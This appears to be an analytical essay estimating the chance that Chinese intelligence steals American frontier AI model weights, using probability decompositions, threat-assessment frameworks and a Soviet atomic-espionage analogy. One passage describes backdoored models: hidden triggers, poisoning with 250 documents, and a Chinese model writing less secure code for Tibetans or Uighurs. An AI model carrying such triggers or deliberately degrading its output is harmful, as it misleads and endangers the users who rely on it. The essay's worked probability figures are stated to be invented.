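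The most specific evidence that China recognized the value of these models concerns Mythos. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. This strongly supports the first two steps of the forecast, that a valuable American model would appear and that China would notice. The reported reaction, however, was to build a rival. A secret order to steal Mythos could have gone out at the same time, but the article gives no evidence either way.

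### Why the order might not come

Lohn thinks China and American companies are competing for different things. If he is right, China's recognition that American models are valuable would lead less directly to an order to steal them. In his account, American companies compete to build the most capable system whatever it costs, hoping for AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China wants its models to be widely used, so it gives away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for most purposes. Even large American companies use them, because they can run a Chinese model on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Lohn warns Americans not to "mirror" their own fixation on the frontier onto the Chinese. Team B made a similar complaint in 1976, that American analysts were crediting Soviet leaders with Western ideas.

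Events since April mostly fit his account. In July, President Xi called for China to encourage "open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi also stressed security and control in that speech, and that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness. *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) says the export proposal promises almost automatic licences for open-source AI. *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the interim rules and then published their models.

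Stolen weights would do little for a strategy of getting models widely adopted, because China could not give away a copy of Claude without revealing the theft. A Chinese company could secretly use the stolen model to train its own. That would help, but distillation already offers part of the same benefit.

Lohn gives further reasons for Beijing to hesitate. China blocks American AI services at its borders. It also appeared to prefer chip shortages to dependence on American suppliers when Washington loosened its controls on AI chips in late 2025. The American commerce secretary told the Senate in April that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Chinese leaders may fear relying on foreign technology that they could lose access to in a crisis.

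Chinese officials may also fear that a foreign model contains hidden harmful behavior. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular word or situation triggers the harm, and such triggers are difficult to find in a finished model. Lohn thinks they know the research on poisoning models with 250 documents. They probably also know of a report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model writes less secure code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine meant to poison models trained to copy its product.

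Lohn concludes that China's incentives to steal American AI are "mixed", but says that China is "certainly taking active steps to acquire the technology". He lists recruiting researchers, smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and training Chinese models on American models' answers. All three can advance Chinese AI without breaking into a laboratory to steal model weights.

His reasons for hesitation apply much better to a whole economy than to an intelligence service. The censors who keep ChatGPT away from the Chinese public have no obvious reason to stop a few hundred hackers from running a stolen model on isolated machines. Hidden triggers would also matter less to the hackers. Letting a stolen model write software for Chinese power stations would be reckless, but a hacker who asks it to find flaws in American software can test each flaw before using it. The mixed incentives therefore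 do more to lower the chance that Beijing wants the weights of a better general assistant than the chance that it wants those of a model like Mythos.

### From an order to stolen weights

Once Chinese intelligence services have an order, they have plenty of people who could carry it out. Lee describes a contractor, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Its hackers worked from 2018 until June 2026, and in 2024 they broke into laboratories of the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. A ministry that employs such contractors can easily add another target.

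But "attempt" can mean very different things. A contractor might send some forged emails and move on after a month, whereas a top-priority operation might occupy a thousand people for several years. An analyst who combines the high chance that a small attempt happens with the high chance that an all-out operation succeeds will badly overestimate the risk of theft. Suppose that, after an order, a small attempt has a 90 per cent chance of happening and a 10 per cent chance of success, while an all-out operation has a 20 per cent chance of happening and an 80 per cent chance of success. The chances of theft are then 9 and 16 per cent, so even a service that might try both has at most a 25 per cent chance of getting the weights, whereas multiplying 90 per cent by 80 per cent would give 72 per cent.

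Fear of discovery could also stop an attempt. According to AsiaOne, in September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. In November President Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". A theft of weights could wreck these arrangements if the United States discovered it. But China has spied during earlier periods of diplomacy, so fear of discovery is a reason to lower q only slightly.

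AI itself may make success more likely. Lohn told the commission that AI could greatly increase China's ability to break into networks and the number of targets it could pursue, but he called the risk "more hypothetical than realized". TeamT5's findings on the number of attacks suggest that part of this risk has since become real. They do not show that the same hackers can now break into better-guarded targets, and defenders are using AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

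An intelligence service that obtained the weights would still need enough advanced chips to run the model. A team of hackers would need far fewer than a company serving millions of customers, so China's chip shortage is less of an obstacle to using a stolen model for espionage than to using it commercially.

### The Soviet theft of atomic secrets

The best historical support for the forecast is the Soviet Union's theft of American and British atomic secrets. By early 1941 Soviet intelligence had asked its officers abroad to look out for research on uranium. That autumn an agent in London passed on a secret British report's finding that a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked on the British project and later at Los Alamos, also offered the Soviets his help that year. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Soviet spying therefore began about four years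 before anyone could show that the weapon worked, and waiting for a finished bomb before worrying about spies would have been much too late.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred from this silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. A Chinese analyst could reason the same way about a company that announces a powerful model and then refuses to sell it.

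The Soviet case also suggests that the five steps need not come in order. Intelligence officers started collecting before Stalin had shown much interest, and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected that some of the material was disinformation. His suspicion resembles the fear of hidden triggers, but it did not stop the spying, because Soviet physicists could check the stolen results. In 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, read the reports and listed what else he wanted to know. A Chinese service with broad instructions to collect intelligence on AI might likewise try to steal model weights before the country's leaders had thought much about it.

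The comparison with Soviet atomic espionage fails in some important ways. The Soviet Union could not buy access to an atomic bomb, as customers can with AI models, and it had no equivalent of the Chinese laboratories that publish models three months behind the American ones. It was fighting for its survival for most of those years, and then faced a rival with a nuclear monopoly. Several of its best sources were volunteers who believed in communism or thought a wartime ally deserved to know. Few employees of American AI companies are likely to feel that way about the Chinese government, so Chinese intelligence services would have to rely more on money, pressure and hacking.

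Soviet spies stole information about the American atomic bomb, in reports that fitted on sheets of paper. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, and they could not test a weapon until August 1949. The historian David Holloway's account suggests that they could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. This is closer to stealing methods for building models than to stealing weights. Weights are harder to smuggle than paper because they take up terabytes, but a thief could use them as soon as they had chips to run them on, which makes weights a better prize than a description of a bomb.

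Writers choose the atomic case because the theft happened. To learn how often states steal a technology once it becomes valuable, an analyst would also have to count the valuable technologies that states bought, developed themselves or did without. This single case shows that a state can start early and complete every step of the forecast, but not how likely that is.

### The forecast in numbers

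Suppose that a model is already valuable and that Beijing knows it. For the coming year, let the chance of an order be 0.5, the chance of an attempt after an order 0.6, and the chance that an attempt succeeds 0.8. The figures are invented, and they are high enough to alarm any AI company. The chance of a theft within the year is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

An analyst who assumes intent sets the first two figures to 1 and reports 0.8, more than three times the original estimate of 0.24. If the analyst instead keeps the original figures, but adds a 0.8 chance that the model is valuable enough and a 0.9 chance that Beijing would recognise its value, the estimate falls from 0.24 to about 0.17.

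To extend the forecast to three years, he has to decide what the 0.5 describes. Perhaps Chinese leaders reconsider the matter every year and are as likely to give the order as not. Each year then has a 0.76 chance of passing without a theft, and the chance of at least one theft in three years is

1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56

Or perhaps the leaders have already decided and will keep to their decision, and the 0.5 describes only the analyst's ignorance of what it was. If they have given the order, the chance of a theft is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in each year and about 0.86 over three. If they have not, it is zero. The chance of at least one theft is then

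0.5 × (1 − 0.52³) ≈ 0.43

The difference grows with time. If China's leaders decide afresh each year whether to attempt theft, the chance that it succeeds within ten years is about 94 per cent. If they have already settled the question, the chance can never exceed 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that China is not trying.

The truth probably lies between the two cases. Intelligence services keep the same priorities for years, but the announcement of a model like Mythos could lead them to change those priorities. An analyst who assumes that theft is ordered and attempted every year would put the chance of theft over three years at 99 per cent, and would have no reason to ask which case was more accurate.

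### What would count against the forecast

The prediction that China will steal models "once they become valuable enough" often has neither a date nor a measure of value, so no outcome can show it to be wrong. A forecaster can count any discovered theft as confirmation and, if none is discovered, can say that the models were not yet valuable enough or that the thieves went undetected. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, makes a broader prediction with a similar problem. It says China is "almost certain to continue" using economic espionage, among other means, to pursue leadership in AI. This is very probably right, but theft of almost any kind would confirm it, and the report names neither a target nor a year.

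Webster noticed the same habit in forecasts that Beijing will soon ban open models. He recalls a professor who said American scholars kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. The professor compared this to waiting for Godot, who never arrives in Samuel Beckett's play. A forecaster can postpone the predicted event indefinitely by saying that China is not yet "rich enough" or that models are not yet "valuable enough".

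A forecaster who expects theft once models become valuable enough can define "valuable enough" by a threshold that others can check without knowing whether a theft has occurred. The threshold could be a developer's decision to withhold a model from the public because of what it can do. The forecast might then read: "Within two years of such a decision, a Chinese state service will make a sustained attempt to copy that model's weights." Mythos met the condition in April 2026, so the deadline would be April 2028. Some observations would count for or against the forecast long before then.

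| Observation | Step it concerns | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A defector or an indictment reveals a request for a named model's weights | Order | Strong support |
| Intruders ignore email and customer records and look for the servers that hold the weights | Order and attempt | Support |
| A Chinese agency runs a copy of a model that its developer never released | All five | Near proof of a theft, if nobody else could have supplied the copy |
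| Intruders could reach the weights but take only research plans or lists of flaws | Order | Evidence against |
| A leaked list of collection priorities covers AI in detail but omits weights | Order | Evidence against |
| Chinese models match the withheld American ones | Value | A weaker motive from then on |

Years without a known theft should also count against the forecast, but how much depends on the share of thefts that become public. Suppose Chinese leaders have already decided whether to order a theft, and an analyst starts with a 50 per cent chance that they ordered one. If every theft became public within the year, a year without one would lower that estimate to about 34 per cent. If only half did, it would fall to about 43 per cent. If an AI company got better at detecting intruders, a year without a known theft from that company would therefore be stronger evidence against an order.

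## How to assess intent separately, and which decisions depend on it

An analyst can revise an estimate of intent only after recording it separately from the estimate of capability. Several published methods require this, but they differ in what counts as evidence of intent, and none produces a probability that can be used directly in p × q × r.

### The Threat Box

Executives may ask their security staff whether China is more dangerous to the company than Iran. In *Quantifying Threat Actor Assessments*, a presentation for the SANS Institute, Andy Piazza answers such questions with a chart called the Threat Box. An analyst scores each adversary for intent and capability and plots the two scores against each other. The analyst does this separately for espionage, destructive attacks, disruptive attacks and crime for profit, because a state that spies on a company may not want to break its machines.

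| Score | Intent: why the actor would target this organisation | Capability: evidence that the actor can carry out this type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It wants something it can get only inside this organisation's network | Several trusted sources confirm that it has done so before |
| 4 | It associates the organisation with an ideology or cause, such as the US government or a war | Credible evidence, moderately confirmed |
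| 3 | It is interested in the organisation's business sector | Some evidence, from few sources |
| 2 | It operates in the organisation's region | Very little evidence, but the attack is feasible |
| 1 | The organisation happens to offer an opening | No evidence, and nobody has confirmed that the attack is feasible |

The analyst then subtracts up to two points from each score. The intent score stays the same if the actor's relations with the United States are strained, drops one point if relations and economic ties are moderate, and drops two if the ties are strong. The capability score stays the same if the group builds new tools for each campaign and can also use software already on the victim's machines, drops one point if the group reuses scarce or expensive tools, and drops two if anyone could get the tools.

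Piazza wants analysts to base every score on reports of what the adversary has done, not on what they imagine they would do in the adversary's place, which he calls the "if I was a bad guy" approach. Much of the case that theft of model weights is imminent relies on that approach. But Piazza's intent scale assumes that the adversary is targeting the organisation. Every level gives a reason for the targeting, so the score measures only how specific that reason is.

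### Scoring a Chinese service against a frontier laboratory

The scores for a Chinese intelligence service depend on whether the analyst asks about spying on the laboratory in general or about stealing a model's weights.

| | Spying on the laboratory | Taking a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 5: a suspected Chinese group emailed malicious files to a few people linked to one AI organisation in 2024 | 5 if the service wants the weights, but no public evidence shows that it does |
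| Deduction for good relations | 0 or 1: the two countries are rivals, but they trade heavily and have opened talks on AI | The same |
| Capability | 5: Chinese services have often stolen data from large companies | 2: no known case, though RAND's experts thought it feasible |
| Deduction for ordinary tools | 0: the best Chinese groups build their own tools and use their victims' | The same |

A 5 for general spying is slightly too high, because the group's exact aim is unknown. There is no evidence to score for the weights. An unreleased model's weights exist only inside the laboratory's network, so any service that wanted them would get a 5 by definition, and an analyst who enters that 5 has assumed that the service wants them. There is also less evidence of the capability to steal weights than of the capability to spy in general. A 2 is surely too low for a service that has broken into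 so many other companies, but Piazza's scale gives higher scores to groups with a public record, and a successful secret theft would not add to that record.

The September advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI should not raise the service's intent score, because it accuses companies of distillation and does not accuse a service of trying to steal weights.

The Threat Box also has no axis for the victim's defences, and the newest evidence concerns those defences. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published in the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026, reported that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The third level should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled state hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access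 to its internal systems. But in August the company had written that its safeguards did not cover state attackers who use previously unknown flaws.

These reviews give reason to raise r, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and perhaps q, the chance that an order leads to an attempt. They have no bearing on whether anyone has given the order. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) covers the same report with China in the headline, but the gaps are just as useful to Russian hackers.

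### NIST's scales and its rules for combining them

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the American standards institute NIST, rates three characteristics of an adversary separately, including capability and intent, each from very low to very high. Capability covers expertise, resources and the ability to mount several successful attacks. Intent covers how much harm the adversary seeks and how much it cares about being detected. A vandal who defaces a website and doesn't mind who notices has very low intent, while an intruder quietly seeking specific sensitive information has moderate intent. Intent is high if the intruder wants to be able to impede an organisation's core work later, and very high if the aim is to destroy that work.

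NIST's intent scale measures how bad the adversary's purpose is. It rates the secret copying of model weights as only moderate and Volt Typhoon's footholds in water companies as high. An analyst who reads the scale as a likelihood will wrongly conclude that sabotage is more likely than espionage, when states spy far more often than they sabotage.

The third characteristic, targeting, is more useful for assessing threats to model weights. An adversary at the bottom of the scale may have no particular target. One higher up picks from a class of valuable organisations, and one near the top uses its own reconnaissance to pursue specific information and employees. The group that emailed a handful of people at one AI organisation belongs in the upper half. A service that had identified the engineers who manage the weights would belong near the top.

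NIST assigns numbers to these levels, such as 21 to 79 for "moderate", but calls them semi-quantitative, which means they have no fixed meaning outside the assessment, so a "very high" intent score of 96 does not mean a 96 per cent chance of attack.

To estimate likelihood, NIST asks how likely an adversary is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to do harm once started. These correspond to p × q and r, so the structure is sound. The trouble comes when the organisation combines them. With p × q at 30 per cent and r at 80 per cent, the chance of a theft is 24 per cent. NIST offers five rules as examples:

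- take the larger figure (80 per cent)
- take the smaller figure (30 per cent)
- use only the chance that an attack starts (30 per cent)
- use only the chance that it does harm (80 per cent)
- take a weighted average (55 per cent with equal weights).

None of the five rules multiplies the two ratings. Each gives a result at least as large as the smaller rating, and the product of two probabilities is never larger than the smaller one. An organisation that treats its ratings as probabilities will therefore overestimate the risk under all five rules, unless one of the ratings is 0 or 1. The fourth rule is a pure case of confusing capability with intent. NIST explains it as the assumption that "if threat events could result in adverse impacts, adversaries will initiate the events".

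NIST lets organisations write their own rule but requires them to state which one they use. That requirement matters more than the examples, because a reader who knows that an organisation used the fourth rule can treat its figure as an upper bound. The guide's glossary is less helpful because it defines "likelihood of occurrence" by the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting" a vulnerability, which leaves out whether anyone would try.

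### Warning signs and competing hypotheses

*Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (Kolva, Ante and Folk, 2023) argues that defenders should look for signs of what an attacker wants. The paper comes from MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the American government. Hacking tools are now so easy to obtain that having them distinguishes few groups from the rest. The criminals who attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021 wanted money, but they also caused a rush to buy fuel. Terrorists might carry out the same kind of attack to cause panic, and the technical difference between the two attacks "may only be a few keystrokes, if any at all".

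If the two attacks look alike on the network, the warning has to come from elsewhere, such as recruitment, money or an informant. Kolva and colleagues call for a set of indicators but do not list any. For theft of model weights, one indicator might be an intelligence service's recruiters approaching the few engineers who run the storage servers and ignoring the famous researchers. Another might be a contractor for the Ministry of State Security looking for software to run models in one American company's proprietary format. An analyst should choose indicators in advance and estimate how often each would appear if nobody had ordered a theft.

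The best-known method for weighing signs like these is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each item is with each explanation. The analyst discards items that fit every explanation and ranks first the explanation with the least evidence against it.

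Suppose the three hypotheses are that a Chinese intelligence service has orders to take a particular model's weights, that it has broad orders to collect on American AI, and that it has no orders concerning AI companies. The 2024 emails count strongly against the third. Distillation by Chinese companies is consistent with all three, so it doesn't help choose between them. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft counts only slightly against the first. The grid therefore eliminates the third hypothesis but barely separates the other two, which are the ones in dispute.

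Psychologists have tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had to judge which of four tribes a man belonged to from twelve clues and the size of each tribe. Half of them used the grid. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent for those who used the grid and 154 per cent for the rest. The grid users were no more accurate, but they were much better at recognising which clues were useful. Adjusting all the analysts' figures to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error by about a third. The grid seems worth using to sort evidence, but the analyst should then give every hypothesis a probability and check that they add up to 100 per cent.

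Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, offers a checklist with separate parts for a state's intent and its ability to act. Stigler, who teaches at the US Naval War College, also suggests arguing, as a mental exercise, that the state has no aggressive intentions. For China and model weights, that argument would include the reported decision to build a rival to Mythos and the risk of hidden behaviour in a foreign model. Stigler admits that his list deliberately leans towards doubt, because most writing on national security leans the other way.

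### Whether the scores are only guesses

A critic can fairly say that these scales turn guesses into numbers that seem more authoritative than they should. Piazza's worked example supports this criticism. He uses a report on Iran's wish to expand its petrochemical industry to score the intent of Iranian hackers towards an imaginary Texan oil company as at least a 4 for "region association", although his scale gives a regional association a 2.

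The subtraction is also doubtful, because a close ally that wants one particular secret scores 5 − 2 = 3, the same as a hostile state with a general interest in the sector. Israel would have scored 3 while it was running Jonathan Pollard inside American naval intelligence. Scores based on past reports are least reliable for a theft that would be the first of its kind. *Consequence is not enough*, a journal article on cyber intelligence, criticizes the field because it mostly reviews past attacks and few researchers work on better ways to assess capability and intent.

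The critic is right about the arithmetic, but leaving out the score does not remove the guess. An analyst who reports only capability has still given intent a value, usually 1, that nobody can see or challenge. If he writes "intent 5, because the weights exist only there", a colleague can answer that this is a reason to want the weights and ask for evidence of an order to obtain them. The score is most useful as a label on a list of evidence. The forecast should be a range of probabilities, in figures or in words with fixed odds, so that others can later compare it with what happened. Some ranges will be very wide, and whether that matters depends on the decision.

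### The break-even calculation

The IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* describes a way to make decisions without agreeing on the probability of an attack. The analyst calculates the lowest probability at which a measure would pay for itself, and the decision-maker only has to judge whether the actual probability is higher. RAND used this approach in 2007 for a proposed rule on the documents travellers need to enter the United States by land, because the data on terrorism were too poor for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

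Let L be the loss from a theft, f the fraction by which a measure reduces its probability, and C the cost of the measure. The measure pays if the probability of theft without it is greater than

C / (f × L)

Suppose that a theft would cost $5 billion and that a measure would halve its probability. If the measure costs $200 million, the threshold is

0.2 / (0.5 × 5) = 8 per cent

If the measure costs $1.5 billion, the threshold is 60 per cent. Suppose one analyst estimates the chance of theft at 24 per cent and another, who assumes intent, reports 80 per cent. The cheaper measure is worth buying on either estimate, with a net saving of $400 million at 24 per cent and $1.8 billion at 80 per cent. The more expensive one would lose $900 million at 24 per cent and gain $500 million at 80 per cent, so the analysts need to settle their disagreement about intent before deciding whether to buy it.

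The thresholds also depend on the other figures. If the loss were $20 billion, the threshold for the more expensive measure would be 15 per cent, and both analysts would buy it. If the cheaper measure reduced the probability by only a tenth, its threshold would rise to 40 per cent, and they would disagree about that one instead. So people who seem to disagree about China may actually disagree about how bad a theft would be.

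It also matters who bears the loss. If $1 billion of the $5 billion fell on the company and the rest on the country, the company's own threshold for the $200 million measure would be 40 per cent. A company that believed the 24 per cent estimate would refuse a measure the country should want. This is an argument for regulation that doesn't depend on exaggerating Chinese intent. Anne Neuberger, a former American security official whom Faisal cites, thinks the laboratories could do much more and the government should make them.

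We can also estimate the value of better intelligence with the same arithmetic. The 24 per cent estimate combines a 30 per cent chance of an attempt with an 80 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. If the company could learn in time whether an attempt was coming, there is a 30 per cent chance that it would buy the $1.5 billion measure and gain $500 million. Otherwise, it would not buy the measure. Knowing would therefore be worth up to $150 million for this decision alone.

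### Which real choices turn on intent

| Choice | How much it depends on China's intent to steal weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory security | Little: it is fairly cheap and also stops criminals, dishonest staff and other states |
| Defences against a top-priority state operation | A lot, unless the loss would be enormous |
| Excluding staff by nationality | A lot |
| Secrecy about models and methods | Partly: secrecy also protects against commercial rivals, but slows research |
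| Export controls on chips | Little: the main case rests on what China could do with its own models |
| Retaliation | It needs evidence of a past act and of who ordered it; a forecast is not enough |
| Racing to build better models | A lot, and a high chance of theft weakens the case |

Many of the laboratories' existing precautions belong in the first row. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that even Meta's senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works. Anthropic vets its staff, controls their access and monitors them for signs of disloyalty. It told investors in a filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. Checking identities is worthwhile whichever government,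 if any, sent the applicants.

To counter distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they find. Companies can base all of these measures on behaviour they observe, so the measures make sense whether or not Beijing gave any instructions.

Excluding people by nationality requires much more confidence about intent. Take a company in which 2,000 people have access to important secrets and 20 of them secretly work for China, the rate that Dean estimates for the end of 2026. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 are Chinese citizens, including 12 of the 20 spies. Excluding all 300 would remove 12 spies and 288 honest employees, and would leave eight spies in place. If there were only two spies, the company would lose nearly 300 honest employees to remove one or two. Chinese intelligence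 could also recruit someone of another nationality. Monitoring everyone's access avoids most of these losses, and would also catch thieves who work for themselves.

A higher chance of theft weakens the argument for racing. Suppose that an American company could gain a 12-month lead over China by hurrying, and that a theft would wipe it out. The expected lead is about nine months if the chance of theft is 24 per cent, and a little over two months if it is 80 per cent. Someone who is sure that China will steal the model therefore has good reason to secure the laboratory before speeding up. Those who want to race because China is racing rely on a claim about a different intent, to build frontier models, which needs its own evidence.

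The sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft are a reasonable model for retaliation because they went no further than the public evidence supported. Punishing Beijing for a theft it is only expected to order would be a form of pre-emption, and Stigler recommends first asking whether pre-emption would make the worst outcome more likely. His example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which removed one presumed threat and led to the rise of the Islamic State.

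### When precautions change the adversary's intent

A break-even calculation treats the adversary's intent as fixed, but the adversary may respond to the measure. NIST expects adversaries not to start attacks they know are beyond them, so strong defences that a service can see may reduce q as well as r. In the 24 per cent estimate, an order has a 60 per cent chance of leading to an attempt. If better security lowers that to 40 per cent and also halves the chance of success, the chance of theft falls by two-thirds, to 8 per cent. Halving the chance of success alone would only lower it to 12 per cent.

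Secrecy can have the opposite effect, because a withheld model is a more tempting target. Suppose that secrecy halves the chance of success to 40 per cent but raises the chance of an order to 80 per cent and the chance of an attempt to 75 per cent. Then

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.24

and the company has paid for secrecy without becoming any safer. These responses are invented, and nobody knows how strongly Chinese officials would react. But a company that leaves them out has assumed that they would not react at all.

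Suspicion of individuals can do just as much harm. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen of having been a communist and took away his security clearance. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, denied it and tried to leave for China. The government kept him in the country until 1955 without proving that he was a spy, then let him go. He went on to lead China's missile programme.
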